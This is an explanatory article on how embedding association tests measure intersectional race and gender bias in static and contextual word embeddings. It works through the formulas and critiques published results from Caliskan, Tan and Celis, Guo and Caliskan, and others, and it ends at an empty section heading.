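# Measuring intersectional bias in contextual word embeddings: effect sizes across many contexts

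## What an embedding association test measures, and why one word gives many scores

An embedding association test is a statistical test for bias in how language software represents words. The software turns each word into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. A researcher picks two groups of people, usually represented by first names common in each, and two ideas, such as career and family. The test then measures whether one group's names are closer to one of the ideas than the other group's names are, and gives the result as a single score.

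The test worked well enough while each word had one vector. Since about 2018, the leading language models have computed a new vector for a word each time it occurs, so the same test on the same model can give quite different scores depending on which sentences the vectors come from. Tests also usually compare women with men, or Black with white Americans, and both comparisons may miss what a model associates with Black women in particular.

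"Bias" has a broad meaning in this literature. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They use "bias" for prior information of any kind, and call a bias "stereotyped" only when it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harm. By this definition, a preference for flowers over insects is a bias, and it was the first one they measured.

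### Word vectors, static and contextual

A word embedding is a vector that reflects which other words tend to appear near a word in a large body of text. Caliskan and colleagues used existing embeddings from GloVe, a method introduced in 2014. Its developers had trained them on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) from the web. Each of the 2.2 million distinct tokens has a vector of 300 numbers, derived from counts of the words that appear near it within a ten-word window. "Nurse" and "doctor" appear near similar words, so their vectors point in similar directions.

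Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching entries sum to 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. Length does not affect the cosine, so (6, 8) and (4, 3) also give 0.96.

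GloVe embeddings are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector. Amy has the same 300 numbers in "The board promoted Amy" and "The baby woke Amy", and those numbers blend all the text in which the name occurred. This blending causes problems even apart from bias. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the 2017 paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) give the example of Will, whose single vector mixes uses of the name with uses of the verb. In one analysis, they dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were least typical of names.

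A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model computes for a word in one particular sentence. The name "Amy" gets one vector in a sentence about the board and a different one in a sentence about the baby. ELMo, BERT and GPT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019 made these embeddings standard. Newer models have since replaced all four, but most of the work on association tests for contextual embeddings used them. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) take a word's vector from the hidden units, the internal values that the network computes on the way to its output. The vector has 768 numbers in the versions of BERT, GPT and GPT-2 they used, and 1,024 in ELMo.

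### The test and its model in psychology

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is adapted from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In the IAT, a person sorts words as fast as possible while the instructions change which categories are paired. Most people are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which ideas are linked in the mind. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. As in the IAT, target words represent the two things compared (flowers and insects, or the names of two social groups), and attribute words represent the two ideas (pleasant and unpleasant).

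Call the two sets of target words X and Y, of equal size, and the two sets of attribute words A and B. For a single target word w, the association is its mean cosine with the words in A minus its mean cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies nearer to A. The test statistic adds up the associations in each target set and takes the difference:

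s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size, d, puts the difference on a standard scale:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test pools the target words, splits them into two sets of equal size in every possible way, and counts the share of splits whose test statistic exceeds that of the real split. If the labels "X" and "Y" made no difference to the associations, the real split should look like any other.

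Four names are enough to see the arithmetic at work. The cosines below are invented.

| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The test statistic is (0.20 + 0.10) − (−0.10 + 0.00) = 0.40. The men's mean association is 0.15 and the women's is −0.05, a gap of 0.20. The four associations have a standard deviation of 0.112, so d = 0.20/0.112, or about 1.79.

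That looks enormous, since psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But four names can be split into a first and second pair in only six ways, and the real split has the highest statistic of the six. Read literally, the formula gives p = 0, because no split exceeds the real one. May and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, use a more cautious rule that also counts ties. This gives p = 1/6, or 0.17, the lowest value possible with four names. Kurita and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, note that a large effect size does not guarantee significance under a permutation test. With eight names in each group there are 12,870 splits, and p can fall below 0.0001.

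The effect size d also always lies between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 when all the names in X have the same association and all the names in Y share a lower one. Half the values then lie half the gap between the groups above the overall mean, and half lie the same distance below it, so the standard deviation is half the gap. Any scatter within the groups makes the standard deviation larger and brings d closer to 0. (If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by one less than the number of words, the limit is slightly lower, 1.94 for two sets of eight.) Cohen's d as psychologists usually compute it has no such limit, because it divides by the spread inside the groups only; for the four names above it would be 2.83. The labels small, medium and large therefore fit WEAT scores only loosely.

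Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so d would still be 1.79 if every association in the table were a hundred times smaller. A high score means that the two groups' names overlap little in how strongly they are associated with A relative to B, but it doesn't measure the absolute size of the gap between them.

### What the test found in static embeddings

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on the GloVe vectors. Eight of the tests repeated published IATs with the psychologists' own word lists, leaving out a few names that were too rare in the web text to have usable vectors.

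| Target words | Attribute words | d, people (IAT) | d, GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's / women's names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
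| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

All eight showed bias in the same direction as in humans, with p-values below 0.02. The other two tests used names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. European American names brought 50% more invitations to interview than African American names. The European American names were also closer to pleasant words in GloVe, with d at 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list.

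GloVe's score of 1.81 against the public's 0.72 does not show that GloVe is more sexist, because the two scores use different kinds of standard deviation. In an IAT it reflects differences among people, whereas in a WEAT it reflects differences among words, and Caliskan and colleagues warn that their "subjects" are words. A WEAT score of 1.81 means that the associations of eight men's names and eight women's names hardly overlap. The direction of the two scores can still be compared, and it has some outside support. Using a related statistic for single words, the same paper found that, across 50 American occupations, how strongly an occupation's vector leaned towards female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation.

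### Groups that two categories define together

Each of these tests separates groups by a single attribute. The race test puts Adam and Katie in one set and Jamel and Latisha in the other, so it averages any association specific to Black women with those that hold for Black men. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the same fault in American courts in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which begins with a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women throughout the period. It dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another case against the same employer, and refused to let them combine the two claims on behalf of Black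 women.

Crenshaw called this way of thinking a single-axis framework and argued that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". In a second case in the same article, Moore v Hughes Helicopter, the court would not let a Black woman represent all the company's women, so she could not use its overall figures on sex or on race. Black women alone made too small a sample to prove anything. Cole (2009), in *Intersectionality and research in psychology*, notes that the term intersectionality goes back to Crenshaw, though other scholars were making similar criticisms at almost the same time.

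Psychologists later looked for such effects in what people say about groups. Ghavami and Peplau (2013), in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, asked participants to describe groups in their own words instead of rating a prepared list of traits. The groups were defined by ethnicity (Middle Eastern people), gender, or both (Middle Eastern women). According to W. W. Norton's *Sexism and Stereotypes*, a textbook chapter, participants gave the combined groups attributes that nobody had given either category alone. They called Middle Eastern women quiet, family oriented and housewives, but used none of these for Middle Eastern people in general or for Middle Eastern men. Descriptions of ethnic groups in general also resembled descriptions of the men more than those of the women. Of the fifteen attributes people listed most often for Black people, twelve were also among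 the top fifteen for Black men, but only five were among the top fifteen for Black women.

An intersectional bias is an association with a group defined by two categories together, such as Black women. An emergent bias is an intersectional bias involving a trait that is not associated with either category alone. Guo and Caliskan give the example of "hair weaves", which Americans stereotypically associate with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general. The distinction matters for measurement because a trait that people attribute to all Black Americans will also appear among those they attribute to Black women. Finding that trait is evidence of an intersectional bias in the broad sense, but it does not show whether the combination of race and gender adds anything.

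### From words to sentences

May and colleagues adapted WEAT to the new models with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They inserted each target and attribute word into short sentence templates, producing sentences such as "This is Katie", "Katie is here" or "This is evil", and applied the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. The templates were meant to be "semantically bleached", carrying almost no meaning of their own, though May and colleagues came to doubt that they had achieved this.

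One of the new tests by May and colleagues was intersectional. It compared how strongly fifteen first names typical of white women and fifteen typical of Black women were associated with two sets of words. One set had eighteen words from the American stereotype of the angry Black woman (loud, hostile, domineering), and the other had eighteen roughly opposite words (quiet, friendly, submissive). Because both sets of names belong to women, a general association of women with mildness cannot produce the result. Older sentence encoders largely showed the stereotype, while newer models, including BERT, gave limited evidence of the biases tested. May and colleagues declined to interpret this as progress, because such a test can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

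SEAT puts words into sentences but still returns one score per test. Each name went into eight templates, and all eight sentence vectors were added to the target set as if each were a separate word. Because the test combines these vectors into a single mean and a single standard deviation, its score doesn't show how much difference the sentence made to the name.

Such choices can reverse the sign of a score. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) kept the templates but used the vector of the name inside the sentence, where May and colleagues had used the vector of the whole sentence. On the career and family test, one version of BERT scored −0.74 with sentence vectors, which links women's names with career, and +0.67 with word vectors, which links men's names with career. Some of the early numbers were also wrong. In *Mind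 Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) traced the odd SEAT results for ELMo to a coding error that retrieved vectors for characters instead of words. Tan and Celis had inherited the error along with the code. In the replication, ELMo's sentence-level score on career and family was 1.38, compared with −0.38 in the original.

Even with correct code, the same model, word lists and formula can give different scores when the sentences change. Suppose the associations for the four invented names came from contextual embeddings, with one sentence for each name. If "The board promoted Amy" replaces "The baby woke Amy", and her association with career rises from −0.10 to 0.10, the effect size d drops from 1.79 to 1.41. If John then gets a sentence about a wedding, and his association falls from 0.20 to 0.00, both groups average 0.05 and d is zero.

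The same kind of choice arises for every word in the test, including the attribute words, and the choices multiply. Guo and Caliskan, whose Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) repeats WEAT on many random draws of sentences, give a small example with four sets of five words, or 20 words in total. If each word occurs in only two contexts, there are 2^20 ways to pick one vector for every word, which allows 1,048,576 effect sizes for one bias in one model.

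## Choosing the group comparisons that can show an intersectional effect

Before sampling any sentences, a researcher has to decide which groups' names to compare. Two of Guo and Caliskan's four intersectional tests measure bias against Black women by comparing their names with white men's. Because these groups differ in both race and gender, a high score could come from an association with Black people's names generally, women's names generally, Black women's names in particular, or some mixture, and the researcher can't tell which from that score alone.

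### Three gaps and a remainder

Telling these apart takes four groups: white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Write m for the average of s(w, A, B) over a group's names. Three gaps have white men as their reference:

gender gap = m(white men) − m(white women)

race gap = m(white men) − m(Black men)

joint gap = m(white men) − m(Black women)

The interaction is what remains of the joint gap after subtracting the other two:

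interaction = joint gap − gender gap − race gap

Suppose white men's names average 0.10, while white women's and Black men's names both average 0.00. Each single gap is 0.10. If the effects of race and gender add, Black women's names will average −0.10, the joint gap will be 0.20 and the interaction will be zero. If Black women's names average −0.15 instead, the joint gap is 0.25 and the interaction is 0.05. An emergent bias is the extreme case, in which both single gaps are zero and the joint gap is not.

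The same number also equals the gender gap among Black people's names minus the gender gap among white people's names, and the race gap among women's names minus the race gap among men's names.

Health researchers also use this decomposition. *Languishing in the crossroad?*, a review of research on mental health, calls the remainder the "excess intersectional disparity", a term from Jackson and colleagues. *Intersectional equity in health care* applies the method to gender and education in northern Sweden, comparing women with little education to highly educated men. Bias can remain even when the interaction is zero. In the additive example above, Black women's names still face a gap twice as large as the gap for either white women's or Black men's names.

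### Tan and Celis's five comparisons

Tan and Celis tested all four groups with the same pleasant and unpleasant attribute words. Of their five tests, one (I5) compares white men with Black women, two compare white men with one of the other groups, and two compare Black women with one of the other groups. The scores below use the vectors of names in template sentences such as "This is Shanice".

| Test | Groups compared | BERT-base | GPT |
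|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | White women / Black women | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| I2 | Black men / Black women | −0.43 | 0.20 |
| I3 | White men / Black men | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| I4 | White men / white women | −0.59 | −0.27 |
| I5 | White men / Black women | 0.42 | 1.26 |

Subtracting I3 and I4 from I5 gives an interaction of 0.16 for BERT-base and 0.42 for GPT. In both models, Black women's names lie further from the pleasant words than the sum of I3 and I4 predicts. Tan and Celis looked at whether scores were significant and whether I5 was larger than either I3 or I4, but they didn't do this subtraction.

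The five comparisons belong to a set of 92 tests on seven models: 34 on gender, 31 on race, 21 that Tan and Celis class as intersectional, and six on disability or age. A test counts once for each kind of vector it was run on (the word alone, the whole sentence, or the word within its sentence). The next table gives the share of tests with a significant positive score at a threshold of 0.01.

| Model | Gender | Race | Intersectional |
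|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| ELMo | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| BERT-base | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT-large | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| GPT | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

BERT-base, at 0.71, is the only model in which the intersectional share is clearly the highest. The paper's running text swaps the overall figures for the two BERT models, and the ELMo row is affected by the coding error that Husse and Spitz found. The intersectional column also includes two comparisons that vary only one attribute. I3 is the race gap among men, and I4 is the gender gap among white people.

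Tan and Celis conclude that bias against Black women exceeds the bias against either constituent group. Wherever I5 was significant, it was larger than both I3 and I4, except for the word vectors of BERT-base. Two biases that simply add together can also produce this pattern. In the invented example, the joint gap of 0.20 is larger than both single gaps, yet the interaction is zero.

The mistake is still common in audits of current language models. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 synthetic datasets in which each identity had its own effect and no two identities interacted. The usual criterion flags a combination that lies further from the average than either of its identities does alone. Used with the usual significance test, which shuffles the identity labels, this criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations per dataset, all of them false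 positives. A test that compared each combination with the sum of its separate effects flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset. Tan and Celis call their own work on interactions preliminary.

They also conclude that race contributes more than gender to the bias against Black women. Across all models and kinds of vector, comparing white men with Black men gave nine significant scores, and comparing white men with white women gave only two. But this result depends on measuring bias by pleasantness. Thirteen of the 20 scores for white men against white women are negative, meaning that the women's names lie nearer to the pleasant words, and a negative score, however large, can't be significant in a one-sided permutation test. The order reverses for career and family, where BERT-base scores 0.67 for men's against women's names and −0.09 for white against Black people's names.

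Comparing every pair of groups also lets readers check the scores against each other. In the published scores for BERT-large's sentence vectors, white men's names are about as close to pleasant words as white women's (−0.05), and white women's are as close as Black women's (0.00), yet white men's are far closer than Black women's (1.68). These scores can't all be right, and 1.68 is the highest I5 score in the paper.

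### The interaction in BERT

Guo and Caliskan's appendix has the scores needed for a fuller calculation. They ran CEAT on every pair among six groups (white, Black and Mexican American men and women) with four sets of attribute words, using 1,000 draws per test. They ran one version of the tests with sentences picked at random for each model, and another with the same sentences for all four models. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the joint gap minus the two single gaps.

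| Attributes (BERT) | Sentences | Gender gap | Race gap | Joint gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | Random | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Career / family | Same | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Mathematics / arts | Random | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics / arts | Same | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Science / arts | Random | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
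| Science / arts | Same | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Pleasant / unpleasant | Random | −0.33 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Pleasant / unpleasant | Same | −0.17 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The joint gap on career and family, 0.90, is the largest in the table, but its size alone isn't evidence of an intersectional effect, because nearly all of it comes from gender and a little from race. Guo and Caliskan found that individual scores changed by up to 0.1 when they increased the number of draws from 1,000 to 10,000, so an interaction of 0.01 or −0.10 is no evidence that the joint gap differs from the sum of the gender and race gaps.

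In the comparison of mathematics and arts, white women's names lean towards the arts compared with white men's, and Black men's names lean very slightly towards mathematics. Adding these two gaps predicts a gap of 0.30 for Black women's names, but the actual gap is 0.72. In the comparison of science and arts, white women's and Black men's names both lean towards science compared with white men's. Testing race and gender separately would therefore predict that Black women's names also lean towards science, but they lean towards the arts.

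Both of these interactions persist in BERT when the sentences change. Results for the other models are less consistent. On mathematics and arts, the interaction in ELMo is −0.05 with random sentences and 0.47 with the shared ones. In GPT-2 it drops from 0.24 to 0.00, and in GPT it is close to zero with either set. This is evidence of an interaction in BERT on two closely related topics, but it is too little to call the interaction a general property of these models.

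### Effect sizes do not strictly add

Subtracting effect sizes this way is a problem because the three gaps are in different units. Each d is measured in standard deviations of the names in its own comparison.

Suppose the names within each group in the additive example scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the gender comparison, the group means are 0.10 apart, so the standard deviation over all the names is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071, and d is 1.41. The race comparison also gives 1.41. In the joint comparison, the means are 0.20 apart, the standard deviation rises to 0.112, and d is 1.79. The interaction is then 1.79 − 1.41 − 1.41 = −1.03, which is large and negative even though the data contain no interaction. Because d cannot exceed 2, the joint d will always be smaller than the sum of the two single d values when both are large.

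BERT's scores are small enough that the distortion is mild. If names scatter equally within every group, dividing d by √(1 − d²/4) converts it to a gap in units of within-group scatter. This is only approximate for scores pooled over many draws, but it changes the mathematics interaction from 0.42 to about 0.47 and the career interaction from 0.01 to about 0.06. The two other ways of calculating the interaction offer a further check, since they would agree exactly with raw associations. They give 0.45 and 0.43 for mathematics with random sentences, and 0.11 and 0.06 for career.

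It is better to avoid the problem by working with unstandardised associations:

1. In each draw, pick one vector for every name in all four groups and one for every attribute word.
2. Compute s(w, A, B) for each name, using the same attribute vectors throughout, and average within each group.
3. Calculate m(white women) + m(Black men) − m(white men) − m(Black women), which is the interaction written out in full.
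4. If a standard scale is necessary, divide by one standard deviation taken over the names of all four groups.

In the example, this gives 0.00 + 0.00 − 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0, as it should. Repeating the steps over many draws gives a distribution of interactions, which a reader can't reconstruct from tables of pooled effect sizes.

A significance test that shuffles names freely among the four groups removes the race and gender gaps along with the interaction, so it tests whether group membership matters at all. Rahul and colleagues instead fit a model in which the effects of each identity only add up, keep its predictions, and randomly flip the signs of the residuals. This preserves the gap for each identity and removes only the interaction. They also found that rounding answers to a four- or five-point scale can create interactions by itself, so an interaction always depends to some extent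 on the scale of measurement.

### Is intersectional bias the largest?

Guo and Caliskan conclude that the biases against Black and Mexican American women are the largest in every model they tested. They base this on four tests, labelled I1 to I4 like Tan and Celis's but unrelated to them. Each test compares white men's names with the names of Black or Mexican American women, and its two sets of attribute words come from stereotypes of the women and of white men.

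Their main results only partly support the conclusion. The table below compares the highest of these four scores with the highest score on any of their other tests of social groups.

| Model | Sentences | Highest intersectional score | Highest other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Random | 1.51 | 1.27 |
| ELMo | Same | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| BERT | Random | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| BERT | Same | 1.00 | 0.49 |
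| GPT | Random | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT | Same | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | Random | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | Same | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The intersectional tests score higher in four of the eight rows, and two of the differences are only 0.02. Guo and Caliskan also report that, with random sentences, 13 of 16 intersectional tests show a significant bias in the stereotyped direction, compared with 9 of 12 gender tests and 8 of 12 race tests. The differences between these proportions are fairly small, and the 13 intersectional tests include two GPT-2 scores of 0.02.

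The bigger problem is that the attribute words change along with the groups. The race tests use pleasant and unpleasant words, while the intersectional test for Black women sets "darkskinned", "ghetto" and "loud" against "blond", "rich" and "leader". Words chosen to fit any two groups should separate those groups better than general words do. The contrast between "darkskinned" and "blond" also partly just describes how people look.

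When the attributes are held constant, the ranking depends on the topic. On pleasantness with random sentences, Black women's names lie nearer to the pleasant words than white men's in ELMo (−0.35), GPT (−0.12) and GPT-2 (−0.60), while BERT has a small gap the other way (0.10). In ELMo and BERT, white women's names lie nearest to the pleasant words and Black men's lie furthest away, a gap of 0.95 in ELMo and 0.70 in BERT. This fits the general tendency to link women's names with pleasant words, which partly offsets the race gap for Black women. It doesn't mean that these models favour Black women more broadly, since in every model Black women's names also lie nearer to family and further from career than white men's.

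Work on newer models suggests that interactions exist but are uncommon. Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models rate 10,000 fictional Indian people on personality and mental health questions, and found an interaction in 3.0% of 738 pairs of identities. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the largest source in every model. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference of differences to study demographic content in model outputs. It reports five interactions in a Llama model, six in Qwen3-14B and one in Phi-4, and calls the effect "real but sparse and model-specific". In résumé screening, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports interactions between race and gender in several models, including two versions of Gemini, but treats those analyses as exploratory.

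By contrast, *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that disadvantages interact in the explanations that models write for students, producing gaps larger than the sum of their separate effects. One of its experiments adds gender, income, caste and disability to a student's profile step by step. The gap would also grow at each step if the effects simply added up, so growth alone cannot show that they interact.

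### Probing the groups without stereotypes

All of these association tests need a pair of ideas to compare the groups on. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, argues that embeddings could represent Black women differently without reproducing any particular stereotype. The paper uses representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that compares whole patterns of similarity, to look for such differences.

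Lepori draws ten items from each of two groups and ten words for a concept, such as "female", then calculates how dissimilar every pair of the 30 vectors is. Lepori also builds two artificial patterns of dissimilarity. One puts the first group and the concept together and the second group apart, and the other swaps the two groups. A rank correlation measures how well each artificial pattern fits the real one. Lepori repeats this for 100 samples and tests whether one pattern fits consistently better.

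| Vectors | Concept | Fit with Black women and concept together | Fit with the other group and concept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, names | Female | 0.091 | 0.669 (white women) |
| GloVe, names | Black | 0.174 | 0.298 (Black men) |
| BERT, sentences | Female | 0.050 | 0.110 (white women) |
| BERT, sentences | Black | 0.253 | 0.289 (Black men) |

All four differences are significant (p < 0.001). Lepori concludes that the embeddings represent Black women as less feminine than white women and less Black than Black men. The difference is very large for GloVe on the female concept and rather small for BERT, whose test sentences use phrases such as "Black woman" instead of names. For GloVe, the "Black" concept consists mostly of country names, which are a weak proxy for American racial identity.

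Neither comparison isolates an interaction, because each uses only two groups. Black women's names might lie further from "woman" because Black people's names, including men's, lie further from all common English words. Lepori's preliminary check on BERT comes closer to a four-group design. Women's names fit the female concept much better than men's among white people's names (0.373 against 0.020), but worse among Black people's names (0.116 against 0.323). This reversal is an interaction in the ordinary sense. Lepori took it as a sign that BERT's vectors for Black women's names carry too little information, and used no names in the main BERT experiments.

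Jiang and Fellbaum (2020), in *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found something similar in BERT with 13 names per group. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction separated the names by race. The second separated white men's names from white women's, but left Black men's and women's names overlapping. This supports Tan and Celis's conclusion about how much race matters, without relying on associations with pleasantness.

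If the effects of race and gender simply added, the difference between men's and women's names would have the same direction for both races. Jiang and Fellbaum report a cosine of only −0.02 between the gender direction for white people's names and the one for Black people's names. But they define a gender direction as the main direction of variation among the names, and for Black people's names that direction doesn't separate men from women, so the low cosine may come from comparing gender with something else. Subtracting the average men's vector from the average women's vector within each race, then comparing the two differences, would be a cleaner test.

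These findings raise a doubt about the four-group calculation, which assumes that "Latisha" stands for a Black woman in the model. Guo and Caliskan's scores ease this doubt. In BERT, the gap on career and family between Black men's and Black women's names is 0.84, slightly larger than the 0.73 between white men's and white women's names. Lepori gave BERT the names on their own, whereas Guo and Caliskan took them from Reddit comments, where a nearby "she" or "her" can supply the gender information missing from the name alone.

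## Finding the attribute words tied to an intersectional group

An association test can detect only the stereotypes that its attribute words describe. The usual word sets, such as career and family, come from psychology tests that compare groups by a single category. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that most methods rely on predefined attributes, which makes them more precise about the biases they target but harder to generalise.

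Guo and Caliskan propose two procedures for finding these words. Intersectional Bias Detection (IBD) identifies words associated with an intersectional group. Emergent Intersectional Bias Detection (EIBD) then keeps only those associated with neither race alone nor gender alone. Both procedures use static GloVe vectors, and CEAT uses only the resulting word lists. A word that is close to Black women's names in GloVe may not be close to them in BERT.

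### How IBD selects words

IBD scores one attribute word w at a time. A and B now stand for the names of two groups:

score(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all names x in A and B

Caliskan and colleagues used the same statistic to compare occupations with employment figures. In an invented example, "confident" has cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 with two Black women's names, and 0.15 with each of two white men's names. The means are 0.25 and 0.15, the standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.061, and the score is 0.10/0.061, or about 1.63. Like d, the score lies between −2 and 2.

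The procedure has three steps:

1. Take twelve first names for each of six groups: Black, white and Mexican American women and men.
2. Score every candidate word for the chosen group against each of the other five groups.
3. Flag the word if any of the five scores exceeds a threshold.

One high score is enough for IBD to flag a word, so it detects intersectional bias in the broad sense, including associations that Black women share with other women or other Black Americans. "Motherly" probably lies closer to Black women's names than to Black men's, and that comparison alone could flag it even if it fits all women equally well. The comparison with white men can flag a word that fits all Black Americans.

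Guo and Caliskan set the threshold using words that people have already linked to particular groups. For each candidate threshold, they compute the true positive rate, which is the share of the group's own words that IBD flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of all other words that it flags. They choose the threshold where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. If several thresholds tie, they take the one with the highest true positive rate.

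### How EIBD removes words, and an error in its formula

EIBD takes the words that IBD flagged and scores them again for one category at a time, comparing women's names with men's and Black people's names with those of other races. According to the paper's main text, it removes every word whose score exceeds the threshold in either comparison. For example, it should remove "motherly" because of the gender comparison.

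The formula in the paper's appendix gives a different result. Call the IBD list W, the words in it tied to race R, and the words in it tied to gender G. The text describes

W − (R ∪ G)

whereas the formula, in its simplest form, is

(W − R) ∪ (W − G)

Suppose W contains "athletic" (tied only to race), "motherly" (tied only to gender), and "confident" (tied to neither). The first expression leaves only "confident". In the second, W − R contains "motherly" and "confident", W − G contains "athletic" and "confident", and their union contains all three words. The full formula also compares each category with itself, which always gives a score of zero. No word exceeds the threshold in that comparison, so one of the sets in the union is the whole IBD list, and the formula, read literally, removes nothing. Replacing its unions with intersections would make it match the text.

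Even the corrected version can misclassify the sum of a race bias and a gender bias as an emergent bias. Suppose a word's average cosine is 0.10 with Black women's names, 0.05 with white women's, 0.05 with Black men's and 0.00 with white men's, so the effects of race and gender add up. If the cosines within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, the word scores 1.41 for Black women against white men, but only 0.82 for women against men and 0.82 for Black against white people. With a threshold of 1, IBD flags the word and EIBD keeps it as emergent. Calculating the interaction from the raw cosines avoids this error, because 0.10 + 0.00 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

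### Testing the two procedures

Guo and Caliskan tested both procedures on 98 words: 73 from the stereotypes that Ghavami and Peplau's participants had listed, and 25 insect names, which should fit no group. The stereotypes, many of them insulting, cover topics such as bodies, sexuality, temperament, intelligence and social standing. For each task, a word counts as positive if it is on the human list for that group.

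The table compares the published accuracies with those of a trivial method that answers "no" for every word. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the highest possible share of flagged words that were correct.

| Task | Positive words | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "no" | Flagged words that were right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, Black women | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% | 44% |
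| IBD, Mexican American women | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% | 43% |
| EIBD, Black women | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 38% |
| EIBD, Mexican American women | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% | 15% |

The paper compares its accuracies with much lower "random chance" rates of 14.3%, 13.3%, 9.2% and 6.1%. These rates are the shares of positive words, such as 14 out of 98, so they equal the accuracy of a method that labeled every word positive. Labeling every word negative would be more accurate than IBD and EIBD on all four tasks, though it would find no positive words.

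An accuracy below the "no" column also means that most of the flagged words are wrong. For Black women, IBD made 18 errors when there were 14 words to find. Errors are misses plus false alarms, and the words to find are misses plus hits, so false alarms must outnumber hits. For the emergent stereotypes of Mexican American women, EIBD made 34 errors when there were six words to find, so if it found all six, it also wrongly flagged 34 others.

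That last result conflicts with the description of EIBD as a filter on IBD's output. At most six of EIBD's 34 errors can be misses, so at least 28 are false alarms. Up to seven of those could be words on the intersectional list but not the emergent one, so EIBD flagged at least 21 words that are on neither list. But IBD made only 17 errors in total for this group, and a filter can't add words. The two evaluations must have started from different lists, probably because Guo and Caliskan chose a separate threshold for each task, although the appendix describes EIBD as reusing IBD's threshold.

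They also chose the thresholds on the same 98 words that they used to measure accuracy, which favours the procedures. With six positive words and 92 others, the true positive rate at the best threshold would typically exceed the false positive rate by about 0.2 even if the scores were random. Choosing the threshold on one set of words and measuring accuracy on another would remove this advantage.

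### What the ROC curves can still show

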